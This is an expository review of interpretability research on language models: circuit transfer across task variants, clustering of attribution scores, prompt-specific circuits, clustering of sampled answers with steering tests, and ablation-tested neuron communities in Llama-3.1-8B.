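A dataset for a single task might unintentionally be a mixture, much like one that combines addition and entity binding. To test this, Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of their four tasks. For example, some indirect-object prompts have three people instead of two, and others have "Person X" and "Person Y" in place of names. In one set of entity-binding prompts, the list always has eight items and the variants differ only in which item the question is about. They found a circuit for each variant and tested it on variants that differed in one respect.

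Let f(C, D) be the faithfulness of circuit C on the test prompts D. The shortfall when the circuit from variant i is tried on variant j is

shortfall(i → j) = f(C_j, D_j) − f(C_i, D_j)

A transfer fails if the shortfall is larger than a noise floor. To set the floor, the researchers repeatedly drew two random resamples of a variant's test prompts and recorded the difference between the same circuit's scores on them. A variant's floor is the 95th percentile of these differences, and each comparison uses the larger of the two variants' floors. The median floor was 0.056.

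In Qwen, for example, the eighth-item circuit scores 0.93 on questions about the eighth item, and the first-item circuit scores 0.27 on the same questions. The shortfall is 0.66, so this transfer fails. The eighth-item circuit scores 1.22 on first-item questions, more than the first-item circuit's 0.80, so the pair transfers in one direction only. The table gives the results for all 136 pairs, counting each model separately.

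| Task | Transfers both ways | One way | Neither way |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Indirect objects | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

We'd expect transfer in both directions if the two variants share a mechanism. One-way transfer is harder to interpret, because one variant's mechanism may include everything the other needs and more, or the two mechanisms may partly overlap. Rai and colleagues also warn that when the model is much less accurate on one variant, a drop may reflect difficulty. Some of the failures are also very small, since the noise floors for addition are so low that a shortfall of about 0.03 can count as one.

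The seven pairs that transfer in neither direction are the best evidence for different mechanisms within a task. Prompts with names and prompts with letters form one such pair in each of the three models. In Llama, indirect-object prompts with three people and those with a distracting extra sentence form another. The other three pairs come from entity binding, and all involve the last of the eight items. One of these failures is marginal, because in Qwen the eighth-item circuit falls short on fourth-item questions by 0.059, only slightly more than the floor of 0.053.

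The total of 136 pairs makes the evidence look broader than it is. Entity binding accounts for 101 of them, and 56 of those compare questions about different list positions, using only eight circuits in each of two models. Still, even a few clear failures are enough to show that a single named task can involve more than one mechanism.

Overlap between circuits is less informative than these tests. It is usually measured by Jaccard similarity, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. The median similarity was 0.45 for pairs that transferred in neither direction, 0.55 for pairs that transferred in one direction and 0.54 for pairs that transferred in both. Circuits from two halves of the same variant reached only 0.58, so a good deal of the difference between any two circuits is unrelated to the variants.

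### From attribution scores to clusters

Data-driven Circuit Discovery follows the usual procedure but groups the examples before averaging their scores. Rai and colleagues call the version they tested DCD-Cluster. It starts with the attribution score of every edge on every example, or 32,491 scores per example for GPT-2.

The next step turns these numbers into ones and zeros. For each example, the algorithm ranks the edges by the size of their scores, ignoring the sign, and keeps the smallest set that makes up 99 per cent of the total. Kept edges become 1 and the rest become 0. If five edges had scores of size 0.50, 0.30, 0.19, 0.008 and 0.002, the first three would add up to 0.99, so the example would become 1, 1, 1, 0, 0. Using ones and zeros stops a few very large scores from dominating the comparison. Ignoring the sign means that an edge working against the right answer counts the same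 as one supporting it.

Principal component analysis then finds the directions along which the examples differ most, and the algorithm keeps each example's coordinates along the first 20. K-means uses these coordinates to sort the examples into K clusters. The researchers then run ordinary circuit discovery on each cluster, which gives K circuits instead of one.

For datasets that mix several tasks, they chose the number of clusters, K, with the gap statistic. This method compares how tightly the examples cluster with how tightly random points spread over the same range would, and picks the smallest K after which the advantage over random points stops clearly growing. It gave seven clusters for GPT-2, seven for Qwen and eleven for Llama. But on datasets from one task it gave far too many, with a median of ten when there were two or three variants. For those datasets the researchers set K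 to the true number of variants. They disclose this and say the results show what the clustering can recover "when K is right".

The clusters also depend on the attribution method. Li and Subramani compared two methods and found that their circuits for the same task had a Jaccard similarity of 0.23. One method's circuits for two different tasks were more similar, at 0.56.

### Seven clusters in GPT-2

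The algorithm is not given the task or variant each example comes from. Rai and colleagues added these labels afterwards to interpret the clusters. They counted how many of each cluster's members came from each variant, and measured how faithful each cluster's circuit was on every example in a held-out test set. The counts describe what the examples in a cluster have in common, while the faithfulness scores give some evidence about whether the model processes them differently from the rest.

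The dataset for GPT-2 contained three variants of the indirect-object task (two people, three people, and letters) and three of sequence completion, which differ in how much of the list the model must match. Of the seven clusters, c1, c5 and c6 contain only sequence-completion examples, with the three variants mixed together. The other four contain only indirect-object examples and partly follow the variants: c2 corresponds to three people, c4 to two people, and both c3 and c7 to letters.

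The circuits confirm the division between tasks. Those from the sequence clusters have high faithfulness on sequence prompts and close to zero on almost all indirect-object prompts, and the reverse holds for circuits from the other four clusters. Within the indirect-object task, a cluster's members and its circuit don't always suggest the same interpretation. The circuit from c3 is most faithful on letter prompts, as its members suggest, but the circuit from c7 is not.

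Someone who read only the members of c7 would label it "letters instead of names". The label fits the members, so its recall is high, but its precision is lower because c3 also contains letter prompts. The label also doesn't show that c7's circuit does better on other prompts. K-means may have split one group of letter prompts arbitrarily, leaving c7 with a smaller sample and therefore a poor circuit. Or the model may process the prompts in c7 in a way that has little to do with letters. Rai and colleagues don't settle this, and doing so would require comparing the prompts in c3 and c7 more closely.

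Separating the two tasks is also not very hard. A repeated list of names looks nothing like a sentence about a trip to the store, so clustering the prompts by wording alone would probably have separated them too. Finding differences within a task is a harder test.

### Comparison with random groups

As a control, Rai and colleagues randomly split the same examples into groups that matched the clusters in number and size, and found a circuit for each group. In GPT-2, each random group contained both tasks and its circuit was faithful on both, as the mixing experiment would predict. The sharp division between the circuits of c1 to c7 therefore came from the clustering.

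Within a task, the clustering did best on the seven pairs of variants that don't transfer in either direction. All the indirect-object examples, and between 87 and 99 per cent of the entity-binding examples, ended up in clusters dominated by one variant, compared with 50 per cent for random groups. The circuits separated the variants less clearly. In four of the seven pairs, different clusters' circuits covered different variants, and a fifth pair showed a weaker version of this pattern. Random groups produced the same division in two of the seven, so the clustering's advantage is modest given how few pairs there were.

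For the other 129 pairs, the clusters' circuits were not consistently more structured than those from random groups. This would be expected if the two variants in a pair share a mechanism, because their circuits shouldn't then cover different examples. But most of these pairs transfer only one way, and if some of those involve partly different mechanisms, the method has trouble detecting the difference.

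Examples can also split cleanly into clusters even when the model processes them with similar mechanisms. In Llama, sums written in symbols, such as "10 + 50 =", and sums asked in words fell into two separate clusters with no errors. Yet each kind's circuit, when tested on the other kind, was at most about 0.03 worse than the circuit found for that other kind. "Sums in symbols" perfectly describes the first cluster's members, but it would be wrong to conclude that the model adds differently there. The attribution scores may have picked up how the model reads the question. They don't respond to every difference in the text, though, since entity-binding prompts that separate items with commas were evenly mixed with those that use full stops.

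The clusters for list position are easier to connect to a mechanism. In both Qwen and Llama, questions about the first item formed one cluster and questions about the eighth formed another (which in Llama also included some about the seventh), while the middle positions were mixed. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) had studied the same kind of task without clustering. Given "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie. Who loves pie?", a model could work out that pie is in the second clause and return the name from that clause. It could instead look for the clause that contains "pie", or follow a pointer that leads directly to "Ann". To tell these mechanisms apart, the researchers copied activity from a run on a list rearranged so that each mechanism would give a different answer.

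With twenty clauses, they found that the position-based mechanism controlled the answer at the beginning and end of the list but accounted for only about 20 per cent of the model's behaviour in the middle, where the other two mechanisms accounted for much of the rest. This would explain why the end positions separate from the middle ones, although neither paper tests the connection. It doesn't explain why the first and last items form two clusters, or why, in Llama, the circuit for each doesn't work properly on the other. If both depend on position, one would expect their circuits to be more alike.

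### Clustering the circuits of single prompts

DCD-Cluster forms clusters before it finds circuits. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, reverse the order by tracing a circuit for every prompt and then clustering the circuits. Their tracing method, ACC++, is designed to explain why an attention head attends to one token and not another. It splits the information available to the head into signals, each the contribution of one earlier part of the model along one direction that the head responds to. It removes the most important signals one at a time until the head's attention to the token drops below a threshold, and treats the removed signals as the cause. ACC++ starts with the parts that directly affect the answer and repeats this process backwards through the model.

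They wrote 3,000 indirect-object prompts, 100 for each combination of fifteen wordings and two name orders. In the ABBA order, the right answer is the first name mentioned, as with Mary in "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". In the BABA order, it is the second, as with Kelly in "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to". For prompts that the model answered correctly, they measured the distance between two circuits as one minus the Jaccard similarity of their signals. They then repeatedly merged the closest groups to build a tree, which can be cut at any height to get more or fewer clusters.

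GPT-2's circuits split cleanly into one cluster for each name order, and wording made no clear difference. Pythia-160M's circuits formed many smaller clusters that followed the wording. Gemma-2 2B's clusters didn't consistently follow either, and several mixed different name orders and different wordings.

Franco and colleagues also examined a representative circuit from each GPT-2 cluster, the one with the smallest average distance to the others. In both representatives, the same attention head in layer 9 copies the right name to the output, but it receives different signals. In the BABA prompt about Jack and Kelly, four earlier heads mark "Kelly" with a signal labelled "second item in a parallel pair", and the layer 9 head attends to the marked name. That can't work for ABBA prompts, because the right name comes first. In those prompts, the head relies on more general signals about sentence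 structure.

This describes the BABA cluster much better than the name order does, because it also covers how the model might find the answer. But it relies on one circuit to represent more than a thousand others, and on a label that a language model wrote. The texts where the signal is strongest are largely code and formulas, in which a 2 follows a 1 or a y follows an x, so "second item" is a reasonable reading but not the only one. Franco and colleagues call such interpretations "suggestive but not conclusive".

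The clusters that Rai and colleagues found for GPT-2 also divided roughly by name order, which is encouraging because the two groups traced circuits in such different ways. But in Rai and colleagues' transfer results, the BABA circuit scores 0.55 on ABBA prompts, almost as much as the ABBA circuit's 0.59, while the ABBA circuit scores 0.52 on BABA prompts, against the BABA circuit's 0.85. The BABA circuit therefore seems to include most of what ABBA prompts need. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) found circuits for a copying task that looked different but worked on each other's inputs, and they point out that Franco and colleagues did not run a transfer test of this kind.

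### Categories known in advance

Both studies built their prompts from templates, so the task, the wording, the order of the names or the position of the queried item was known for every prompt. These labels made it possible to interpret a cluster by counting how many of its members fell into each category. Ordinary text has no such labels, so an analyst with a cluster of web pages has to guess which properties to count. The analyst also can't set K to the true number of groups, which is unknown.

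Gemma's circuits for English prompts formed clusters that neither name order nor wording could describe, and these clusters still have no label. Franco and colleagues suggest that the model is sensitive to finer details than the ones they tracked. When they gave it similar prompts in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese, the circuits clustered by language. The researchers could label these clusters only because they had chosen to vary the language.

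## Clusters of answers that share a mechanism but not a meaning

Every cluster so far has contained predictions on different texts. A model can also give many different answers to one prompt, because text-generation programs usually pick each token at random, in proportion to the model's probabilities. Cho and colleagues clustered such answers. Because the answers all follow the same prompt, researchers can't label a cluster by counting which templates its prompts came from, the method used in the studies of indirect objects.

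Their main experiment used Qwen3-8B and 300 questions from AmbigQA, a collection of ambiguous questions. They sampled 500 different answers to each question, each at most 20 tokens long, and clustered the answers to each question separately. Answers that the model assigned higher probability counted for more in the clustering.

### Two descriptions of each answer

Cho and colleagues describe an answer's meaning using an embedding model, a separate network that turns texts into vectors so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. They give the model the question and the answer, then average its output over the answer's tokens.

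The description of an answer's mechanism is a list of attribution scores for the transcoder features active on the words of the question. For each token of the answer, a feature's score measures its contribution to the token's logit relative to the average logit of the whole vocabulary. The feature's score for the answer is the average of its scores for the tokens, so a feature that scores 0.6 and 0.2 on a two-token answer gets 0.4.

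The model reads the question before it writes anything, so a feature's activation on a word like "sang" is the same for all 500 answers. Only the slope, the other factor in the score, differs. Two answers therefore count as mechanistically similar when the same features of the question push the model towards both. The model may still compute them differently, because the scores omit whatever it works out from its own earlier words. In a check on the smaller Qwen3-4B, those earlier words mattered less than the question at first but about as much by around the 25th token, so the omission is probably tolerable for answers of 20 tokens.

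### What a cluster costs

The algorithm looks for the clusters that minimise

L = H + β × [γ × D(meaning) + (1 − γ) × D(mechanism)]

H is the entropy of the clusters, −Σ p log p, where p is each cluster's share of the total probability weight. It is 0 if all the answers are in one cluster and 0.69, with natural logarithms, if they form two equal clusters. D(meaning) is the average squared distance between an answer's meaning vector and the mean of its cluster. D(mechanism) is the average distance between an answer's attribution scores and its cluster's median scores, measured as the sum of the absolute differences over all features. Cho and colleagues call these two averages distortions. More clusters mean less distortion but more entropy.

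The parameter β sets how strongly the objective penalizes distortion. With β near zero, the best solution is a single cluster, and with a very large β, each answer gets its own cluster. γ divides the weight between meaning and mechanism, so only meaning counts at γ = 1 and only mechanism at γ = 0.

The algorithm starts with one cluster and alternates between updating assignments and centres, as k-means does. After each round it tries splitting and removing clusters, and keeps a change only if L falls. Suppose a cluster holds 40 per cent of the weight. Splitting it into equal halves would add 0.4 × 0.69, or 0.28, to the entropy. If the split reduced D(meaning) by 0.02 and D(mechanism) by 0.8, then at β = 1 and γ = 0.5 the weighted D terms would fall by 0.41. That is more than the entropy would rise, so the algorithm would keep the split. At β = 0.5 they would fall by only about 0.2, so it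 would reject the split.

In one real case, a split lowered L from 4.61 to 4.57 by separating answers that mention the model's knowledge cut-off from answers phrased "as of now". In another, two clusters overlapped in both meaning and mechanism, and removing one lowered L from 5.54 to 5.42. The researchers choose β, which largely determines the number of clusters, so they don't have to choose that number directly.

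A γ of 0.5 gives meaning and mechanism equal weight, but the two distortions are on very different scales. At β = 1 and γ = 0.5, D(meaning) averages 0.18 and D(mechanism) 9.15, so mechanism contributes about 50 times as much to L. With all the answers in one cluster, D(meaning) is only about 0.26. Eliminating it completely would lower L by 0.13, while the entropy of an even split would add 0.69 to L. Differences in meaning could therefore hardly ever justify a split at these settings, and the joint clusters are mostly clusters by attribution. Raising γ to 0.9 at β = 1 puts nearly all the answers in one cluster, with an average entropy of 0.08.

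Cho and colleagues report that their algorithm achieved a lower combined distortion than k-means on meaning or attribution alone in 94 per cent of settings. This is weak evidence for using both descriptions, because the algorithm beat k-means on attribution even at reducing D(mechanism). At β = 1 and γ = 0.5, the algorithm's D(mechanism) was 9.15, compared with 29.48 for k-means on attribution. Taking meaning into account can't explain that difference. A likelier reason is that k-means minimises squared distances from a mean, while D(mechanism) measures absolute distances, which are smallest around a median.

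### Who sang the song?

Their most detailed example is the question "Who sang the song 'If god was one of us?'" Joan Osborne had a hit with "One of Us" in 1995, but the model had evidently not learned this, and its 500 answers name many different artists. With γ and β both at 0.5, the algorithm found three clusters. Answers in the first cluster name a solo artist and put the song's title in bold. Answers in the second name a band and add some detail, such as "The Highwaymen, a country music supergroup", followed by a list of its members. Answers in the third have little formatting and don't put the title in bold.

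The paper's examples from the first and third clusters differ only in their formatting and in the singer they name, Gloria Gaynor in one and Dusty Springfield in the other. The formatting is the difference that matters, but a reader looking for shared content would ignore it, or would never see it if the software displayed the answers as plain text. That reader would naturally conclude that the singer made the difference, and might propose the labels "disco" and "1960s pop". Reading more answers would refute both labels, because the artists vary widely within each cluster. The reader might then try "names the wrong artist", which has high recall but poor precision, because it also fits most answers in the other two clusters.

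Raising β to 0.75 gave five clusters. The band cluster split into answers that list a supergroup's members and answers that describe a band by genre, such as "The Temptations, a legendary Motown group". The solo-artist cluster with bold titles stayed much the same. Raising β to 1 gave nine clusters. The cluster with plain titles split into six, including one for the names of groups and another for solo singers with a first and last name. The other four clusters were replaced by three, so the finer clusters don't all nest inside the coarser ones.

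Cho and colleagues traced these divisions by subtracting the average of all the clusters' centres from each centre and comparing the 100 features with the largest remaining values. The band cluster had a Jaccard similarity of 0.79 with the supergroup cluster and 0.65 with the genre cluster, while most clusters at the same β scored below 0.5. The comparison shows that the features differ in how much they favour each kind of answer. It doesn't show that successive splits activate "genuinely distinct neural pathways", as they conclude, because all these features are active on the same question whichever answer follows. Subtracting the average also exaggerates the contrast, because it removes what the clusters have in common.

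The clusters may reflect style more than content partly because the method averages over all the tokens in an answer. A singer's name takes up only a few tokens, and each counts the same as a token for formatting or stock phrasing. Bold type also adds tokens. The clusters may therefore reflect which tokens the answers contain as well as how the model chose them. Michaud and colleagues tried to limit this problem by leaving the token tables out of their gradients. Scoring only the singer's name could produce quite different clusters from the same 500 answers.

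### Steering a cluster's answers

To test whether the features associated with a cluster affect its answers, Cho and colleagues first choose a representative member. They choose the answer nearest the cluster's centre, using the same weighted distances as the clustering, but they also multiply each distance by the answer's probability weight, so they pick the less likely of two equally central answers. They then take the 5 or 10 features with the largest attribution scores for that answer, ignoring the sign, and rescale each at the word and layer where it is active.

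The strength of the change, ε, runs from −1 to 1. At ε = 1, features that support the representative answer double and features that count against it drop to zero. At ε = −1, the two effects are swapped. If these features matter to the whole cluster, the logits of its other answers should rise steadily with ε. A rank correlation between ε and the change in logits measures this, and is 1 if the logits always rise with ε.

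For comparison, the researchers used the features of a random member of the same cluster and those of representatives from clusters based on meaning alone. The table gives the range of average correlations over nine combinations of β and γ. The researchers used 209 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam.

| Model and questions | Representative of joint cluster | Random member of joint cluster | Representative of meaning-only cluster |
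| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B, AmbigQA | 0.20 to 0.35 | 0.10 to 0.22 | −0.13 to 0.05 |
| Qwen3-4B, AmbigQA | 0.68 to 0.84 | 0.65 to 0.83 | −0.02 to 0.14 |
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 0.31 to 0.52 | 0.30 to 0.53 | −0.05 to 0.03 |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | −0.04 to 0.08 | −0.01 to 0.10 | −0.04 to 0.03 |

In the main experiment (first row), the joint clusters do better than either alternative, but the correlations are modest. An average of 0.3 could arise if 65 per cent of clusters responded perfectly and the other 35 per cent perfectly in reverse, though the real mixture is surely less extreme. The first row also averages over tests that changed only supporting or only opposing features. Changing both kinds together, as in the second row, gives correlations of 0.22 to 0.49. At β = 1 and γ = 0.5, a strength of −1 lowered the logits by an average of 1.80 and a strength of 1 raised them by 0.63. For the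 meaning-only clusters, both changes lowered the logits, by 0.38 and 0.51, so altering those features disrupted the answers without steering them.

The results for Qwen3-4B on AmbigQA are much stronger, and there a random member works as well as the representative. Cho and colleagues attribute this to members of a cluster sharing 93 to 95 per cent of their top features. We'd expect this overlap if the members share a mechanism, provided that the top features differ between clusters. By the same reasoning, the representative's advantage on Qwen3-8B suggests that the members of those clusters have less in common, though Cho and colleagues count it in favour of their method.

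On MMLU, Qwen3-8B showed no consistent response to steering. A strength of −1 should have lowered the logits but raised them by about 4 to 5. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that this result is less decisive than their clustering results. The exam questions alone can't explain the failure, since the smaller model did respond to steering on them.

The two models also differ in which features have more influence. In Qwen3-8B, steering only the supporting features gave correlations of 0.24 to 0.42 on AmbigQA, while steering only the opposing ones gave 0.06 to 0.20. In Qwen3-4B, the opposing features were the effective ones, with correlations of 0.79 to 0.89. An analyst who labelled a Qwen3-4B cluster from the features that support its answers would be relying on the less influential ones.

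### The "production funding" cluster

For one question about a home-renovation programme, Cho and colleagues labelled a cluster of answers "production funding". Its representative answer is "funded through the production budget". Amplifying that answer's features raised the logits of every other answer they tested, such as "funded by the production company". The average rise was 0.598, which multiplies a word's odds relative to a typical word by about 1.8.

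The randomly chosen member was "spinoff of the original Holmes on Homes series". Amplifying its features raised the other answers by only 0.068, and 70 per cent of them gained. The researchers take the contrast with the representative as evidence that the representative captures something the cluster shares. But the spin-off answer has nothing to do with funding, so the label doesn't fit every member. At a strength of −1, its features also lowered the funding answers by 0.334, compared with 0.189 for the representative's own features. Judged by suppression alone, the spin-off answer therefore has more influence on the cluster's answers than the representative, which the label describes best.

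A second cluster, labelled "not recognized", shows the opposite mismatch. Its representative is an answer saying the programme is not a widely recognised or officially documented show, and steering with the representative's features moved the other answers in the expected directions, by 0.239 and −0.228. The random member begins "not a well-known or", so it also fits the label, but amplifying its features did almost nothing, and suppressing them raised the other answers by 0.258. These are only two clusters, but in both, whether a member fit the label was a poor guide to its effect under steering.

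### Other features and other labels

In a plain-language summary, Cho and colleagues write that the patterns are "not mere correlations, but a handle for controlling the direction of responses". This seems fair for the features taken together where the correlation is clearly positive. But part of the effect is almost guaranteed. An attribution score already estimates how much a feature raises an answer's logits, so amplifying the highest-scoring features should raise them unless the estimate is bad. The less predictable result is that the effect carries over to other members of the cluster. The test also compares a cluster's words with the whole vocabulary, so features that made every answer to the question more likely would pass. Researchers could rule this out by amplifying one cluster's features and checking that its answers gain more than those in other clusters.

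Other features might have worked just as well, and Cho and colleagues say that their intervention doesn't guarantee uniqueness. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, give a mathematical reason for doubt in the related case where a researcher adds a vector v to a layer's activity. For small changes, the effect on the logits is approximately Jv, where J is the matrix of slopes. If Jw = 0 for some other vector w, then J(v + w) = Jv, so v and v + w steer the model identically and a researcher can't tell from the output which one the model uses.

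Their experiments add less, because the results could have other explanations. When they steered two models for traits such as formality and politeness, adding a random perpendicular vector of length 1 made little difference, but that vector may just have been short compared with v. In another test, two vectors for sentiment pointed in nearly opposite directions but had similar effects, which would also happen if neither did much. Rescaling 5 or 10 named features is more constrained than adding an arbitrary vector, but a different set of features could still have the same effect. Features can also compensate for one another, and *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) reports that steering several together revealed a role that this compensation had hidden when each was steered alone.

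Successful steering also may not reproduce what the model normally does. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) studied vectors that made one model put verbs in the past tense and another translate English into Spanish. The effective vectors were 77 and 26 times as large, respectively, as the typical natural difference between a prompt that demonstrated the task correctly and one that scrambled it. Scaled down to that natural size, they did very little. Cho and colleagues stay closer to normal activity because they never more than double a feature's activation, but their test doesn't show that the model ordinarily produces different styles of answer by varying these features. It can't do so on a given question, because the features' activations are the same for every answer.

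The steering test never uses the labels, so its results are not direct evidence about them. The features and the logits would be the same if "production funding" were called "cluster 1". Reading the texts that activate the features might not supply a better name either. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) found that features whose activations match a concept are often poor at steering a model towards it, and that the effective ones are those whose associated words match their effect on the output. Cho and colleagues leave labelling to future work. They note that one cluster can mix several kinds of variation, such as the answer given, its formatting and the amount of hedging, and suggest checking proposed explanations by ablation or steering.

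Such a check needs a prediction that depends on the label. Shih and colleagues give a good example in a separate experiment, where they trained a language model to write down the current state after each move in a series. They labelled part of its internal activity as one component of that state, reversed the component without changing the text, and predicted that the model would apply the next move to the altered state. It did so in 80 per cent of cases for one set of moves and 91 per cent for another, compared with about 2 per cent after random edits, and its answer changed appropriately when they changed the move. For the song clusters, if the label "solo artist, title in bold" is right, amplifying the cluster's features should make bold type more likely before any singer's name, including names that appear only in other clusters. If the features instead favoured particular singers, the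 label would be wrong, even if steering raised the logits of every answer in the cluster.

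## Neuron groups labelled from their effects on predictions

Cho and colleagues steered the features behind their clusters but did not use the labels in the test. A labeller can instead start from an intervention and describe what it changed. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026), Shilov, Fel and colleagues did this for thousands of groups of neurons in Llama-3.1-8B. They removed each group, recorded how the model's predictions changed, and had another language model label the group from the results.

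Their algorithm groups neurons, whereas the earlier ones grouped predictions, prompts or answers. The paper calls each group a neuron community. Ablating a community shows which prompts it matters for, and this set of prompts serves as a cluster, except that one prompt can be in several sets and most prompts are in none.

### From ten million prompts to groups of neurons

Each prompt is a text that stops at some point, and the model has to predict the next token. Half of the ten million prompts came from educational web pages, a quarter from Wikipedia and a quarter from web pages about mathematics. The researchers added almost 500,000 more to cover behaviours involving, for example, program code and the grammar of other languages. The prompts include many for which Llama's prediction is uncertain, whereas Michaud and colleagues had kept only tokens that a small model predicted almost with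 certainty.

For each prompt, the method scores every neuron at the last token by multiplying its activation by the slope of log P, where P is the probability of the model's top prediction, whether or not that prediction is correct. The method ignores the score's sign, so a neuron that lowers the top prediction's probability can rank as high as one that raises it. It keeps the five highest-scoring neurons in each of the first 30 layers, or 150 out of about 430,000. Like Arora and colleagues, the researchers work with ordinary neurons, without an autoencoder.

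These scores miss some neurons that matter. Earlier work had linked 28 neurons in layer 18 to addition, but only 17 of them were among the 40 with the highest average scores on plain addition prompts. On similar questions about weekdays, the scores recovered 14 of 15 neurons.

The researchers next look for neurons that tend to make the top five on the same prompts. Some neurons score highly so often that they share prompts with almost every other neuron, so the researchers compare the number of prompts two neurons share with the number expected by chance. In an invented example, two neurons each make the top five on 10,000 of the ten million prompts. They would share about 10 prompts by chance. If they share 1,000, the excess is 990, and dividing this by the standard deviation expected by chance, about 3.2, gives a z-score of roughly 313. This z-score is the strength of the link between the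 two neurons. Pairs with a z-score below 8 or fewer than five shared prompts get no link.

The Leiden community detection algorithm then divides this network into groups with strong links inside them. It tries to make a total as large as possible, where each pair of neurons in the same group adds its z-score minus a fixed penalty called the resolution. Grouping the two neurons from the example adds 57 to the total at a resolution of 256, so they belong together, but would subtract 199 at 512, so they belong apart. Higher resolutions therefore give smaller, tighter groups. The researchers used six resolutions from 32 to 1,024, pooled the results, and kept groups of up to 128 neurons. They set aside 17 "always on" neurons, which were in the top five on more than a fifth of all prompts.

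At any one resolution, each neuron belongs to only one group, even if it takes part in several mechanisms. Michaud and colleagues' method similarly put each prediction in a single cluster.

### Removing a group and keeping only the group

To test a group, the researchers need to measure how far an ablation moves the model's probabilities for the next token. They use **KL divergence**:

D(p ‖ q) = Σ p(t) × log(p(t) / q(t))

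Here p(t) is the probability of token t in the intact model, q(t) is its probability after the ablation, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The result is 0 if nothing changes, and it has no upper limit. Suppose only two tokens are possible, with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. If an ablation swaps them, the KL divergence is 0.83, using natural logarithms. If it changes them to 0.6 and 0.4, the KL divergence is 0.09.

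All three tests set activations to zero at the last token, within a set of layers S where the group has neurons.

| Test | Neurons ablated in the layers S | To pass, KL must be |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Necessity | The group's own | At least 0.7 |
| Sufficiency | All except the group's and the always-on ones | At most 0.2 |
| Layer necessity | All except the always-on ones | At least 0.7 |

Layer necessity prevents groups from passing the sufficiency test trivially. If the neurons in a layer hardly affect a prediction, any group in that layer will look sufficient, because removing the other neurons hardly changes the prediction. Shilov and colleagues say that a group explains a prompt when it passes all three tests on that prompt for the same set of layers.

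The sufficiency test resembles faithfulness but covers less of the model, because the attention heads and all the other layers stay intact. A group that passes is therefore sufficient only within the chosen layers and is far from a complete circuit. The test is stricter in another way, because KL divergence compares all the probabilities, while faithfulness usually compares a right answer with a wrong one. The group therefore also has to preserve the model's mistakes.

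### The words that follow "an"

One group of neurons promotes words that begin with a vowel after "an". For the prompt "Diagnostic services play an", the intact model's top prediction is "essential", with a probability of 0.75. Without the group, the top prediction is "crucial", with a probability of 0.33. "Crucial" has a similar meaning but doesn't fit after "an", so a label about meaning, such as "importance", is unlikely to be right.

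The group explains 20,339 held-out prompts, and 99.7 per cent of them end in "an". By the definitions given earlier, this is the label's recall. It leaves open whether the group matters after "an" in general or only in certain texts. Precision requires starting from the label instead, with prompts that fit it whether or not the group explains them. (Shilov and colleagues use the two terms the other way round, because they are rating the group as a detector of the behaviour.)

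They therefore sampled 8,000 prompts ending in the article "an", independently of the group's results. They tested six of the group's neurons, each from a different layer between layer 2 and layer 14. Before any ablation, the top prediction had an average probability of 0.57.

| Neurons ablated in the six layers | Median KL | Average change in the top prediction's probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
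| The six | 4.99 | 0.42 |
| All except four always-on neurons | 3.15 | 0.38 |
| All except the six and the four always-on neurons | 0.053 | 0.08 |

These layers contain 86,016 neurons, and ablating six random ones left most predictions almost unchanged. The medians are far beyond the thresholds for passing, so the label's precision must be fairly high, though the paper gives no percentage to compare with the 99.7. The model hardly needs the group for some prompts that fit the label, such as "to give you an", where the phrase itself makes "example" likely.

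Removing the six neurons changes the predictions more than removing nearly all the neurons in their layers. This may be because some of the other neurons make words that don't fit "an" more likely, and the larger removal takes away their influence too.

### Neurons that can replace one another

To find out what each of the six neurons contributes, the researchers took 100 prompts that the group explains and tried all 64 combinations of keeping or ablating each neuron. Each time, they kept the always-on neurons and ablated all the other neurons in the six layers. The table gives some of the results, naming each neuron by its layer.

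| Neurons kept | Average KL |
| --- | --- |
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| Only layers 5 and 14 | 0.07 |
| Only layers 5 and 12 | About 0.2 |
| All except layers 5 and 14 | 0.65 |
| Only layer 14 | 0.68 |
| All except layers 5, 12 and 14 | 2.20 |
| None | 4.56 |

The layer 14 neuron alone produces most of the group's effect on predictions, yet removing it from the full group makes almost no difference. If researchers had ablated the neurons one at a time, they would have concluded that none of them mattered. Shilov and colleagues call this pattern "redundant voting".

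The results also suggest that several neurons push towards the same words separately, rather than the layer 5 neuron detecting the article and the layer 14 neuron responding to that detection. The layer 14 neuron can produce much of the group's effect without the layer 5 neuron, and the neurons in layers 5 and 12 can produce most of it without the layer 14 neuron. The label "promotes vowel-initial words after 'an'" fits either reading, because it describes only the group's overall effect, not how the members produce it.

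Other groups are less redundant. A seven-neuron group copies names from earlier in the text, such as "Delta" in a passage about a file called Delta.exe. Removing one of its neurons raised the average KL divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

### Labels written from predictions before and after

Shilov and colleagues had a language model, gpt-5.6-terra, label all 5,281 groups that were found at a resolution of 256 and explain at least ten held-out prompts. For each group, the labeller received up to 100 of those prompts, cut to their last 200 characters, each with the token that actually came next. It also received Llama's three most likely tokens and their probabilities, before and after the group was removed. The researchers instructed it to focus on how the predictions changed and ignore the topic of the text.

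In one request, the researchers asked for a category from a list of 23, and they combined these categories into eight classes. In a second, they asked for a three-part description of what the group does, what a typical prompt looks like, and what happens when the group is missing. For each class, the table shows its share of the groups and its share of the prompts that the classified groups explain.

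| Class | Share of prompts (%) | Share of groups (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Common phrases | 31.3 | 42.3 |
| Token suppression | 19.6 | 19.5 |
| Formatting | 19.4 | 9.3 |
| Grammar | 15.3 | 2.9 |
| Sub-word completion | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| Topic | 3.0 | 9.0 |
| Retrieval and computation | 2.9 | 3.7 |
| Other | 2.5 | 5.3 |

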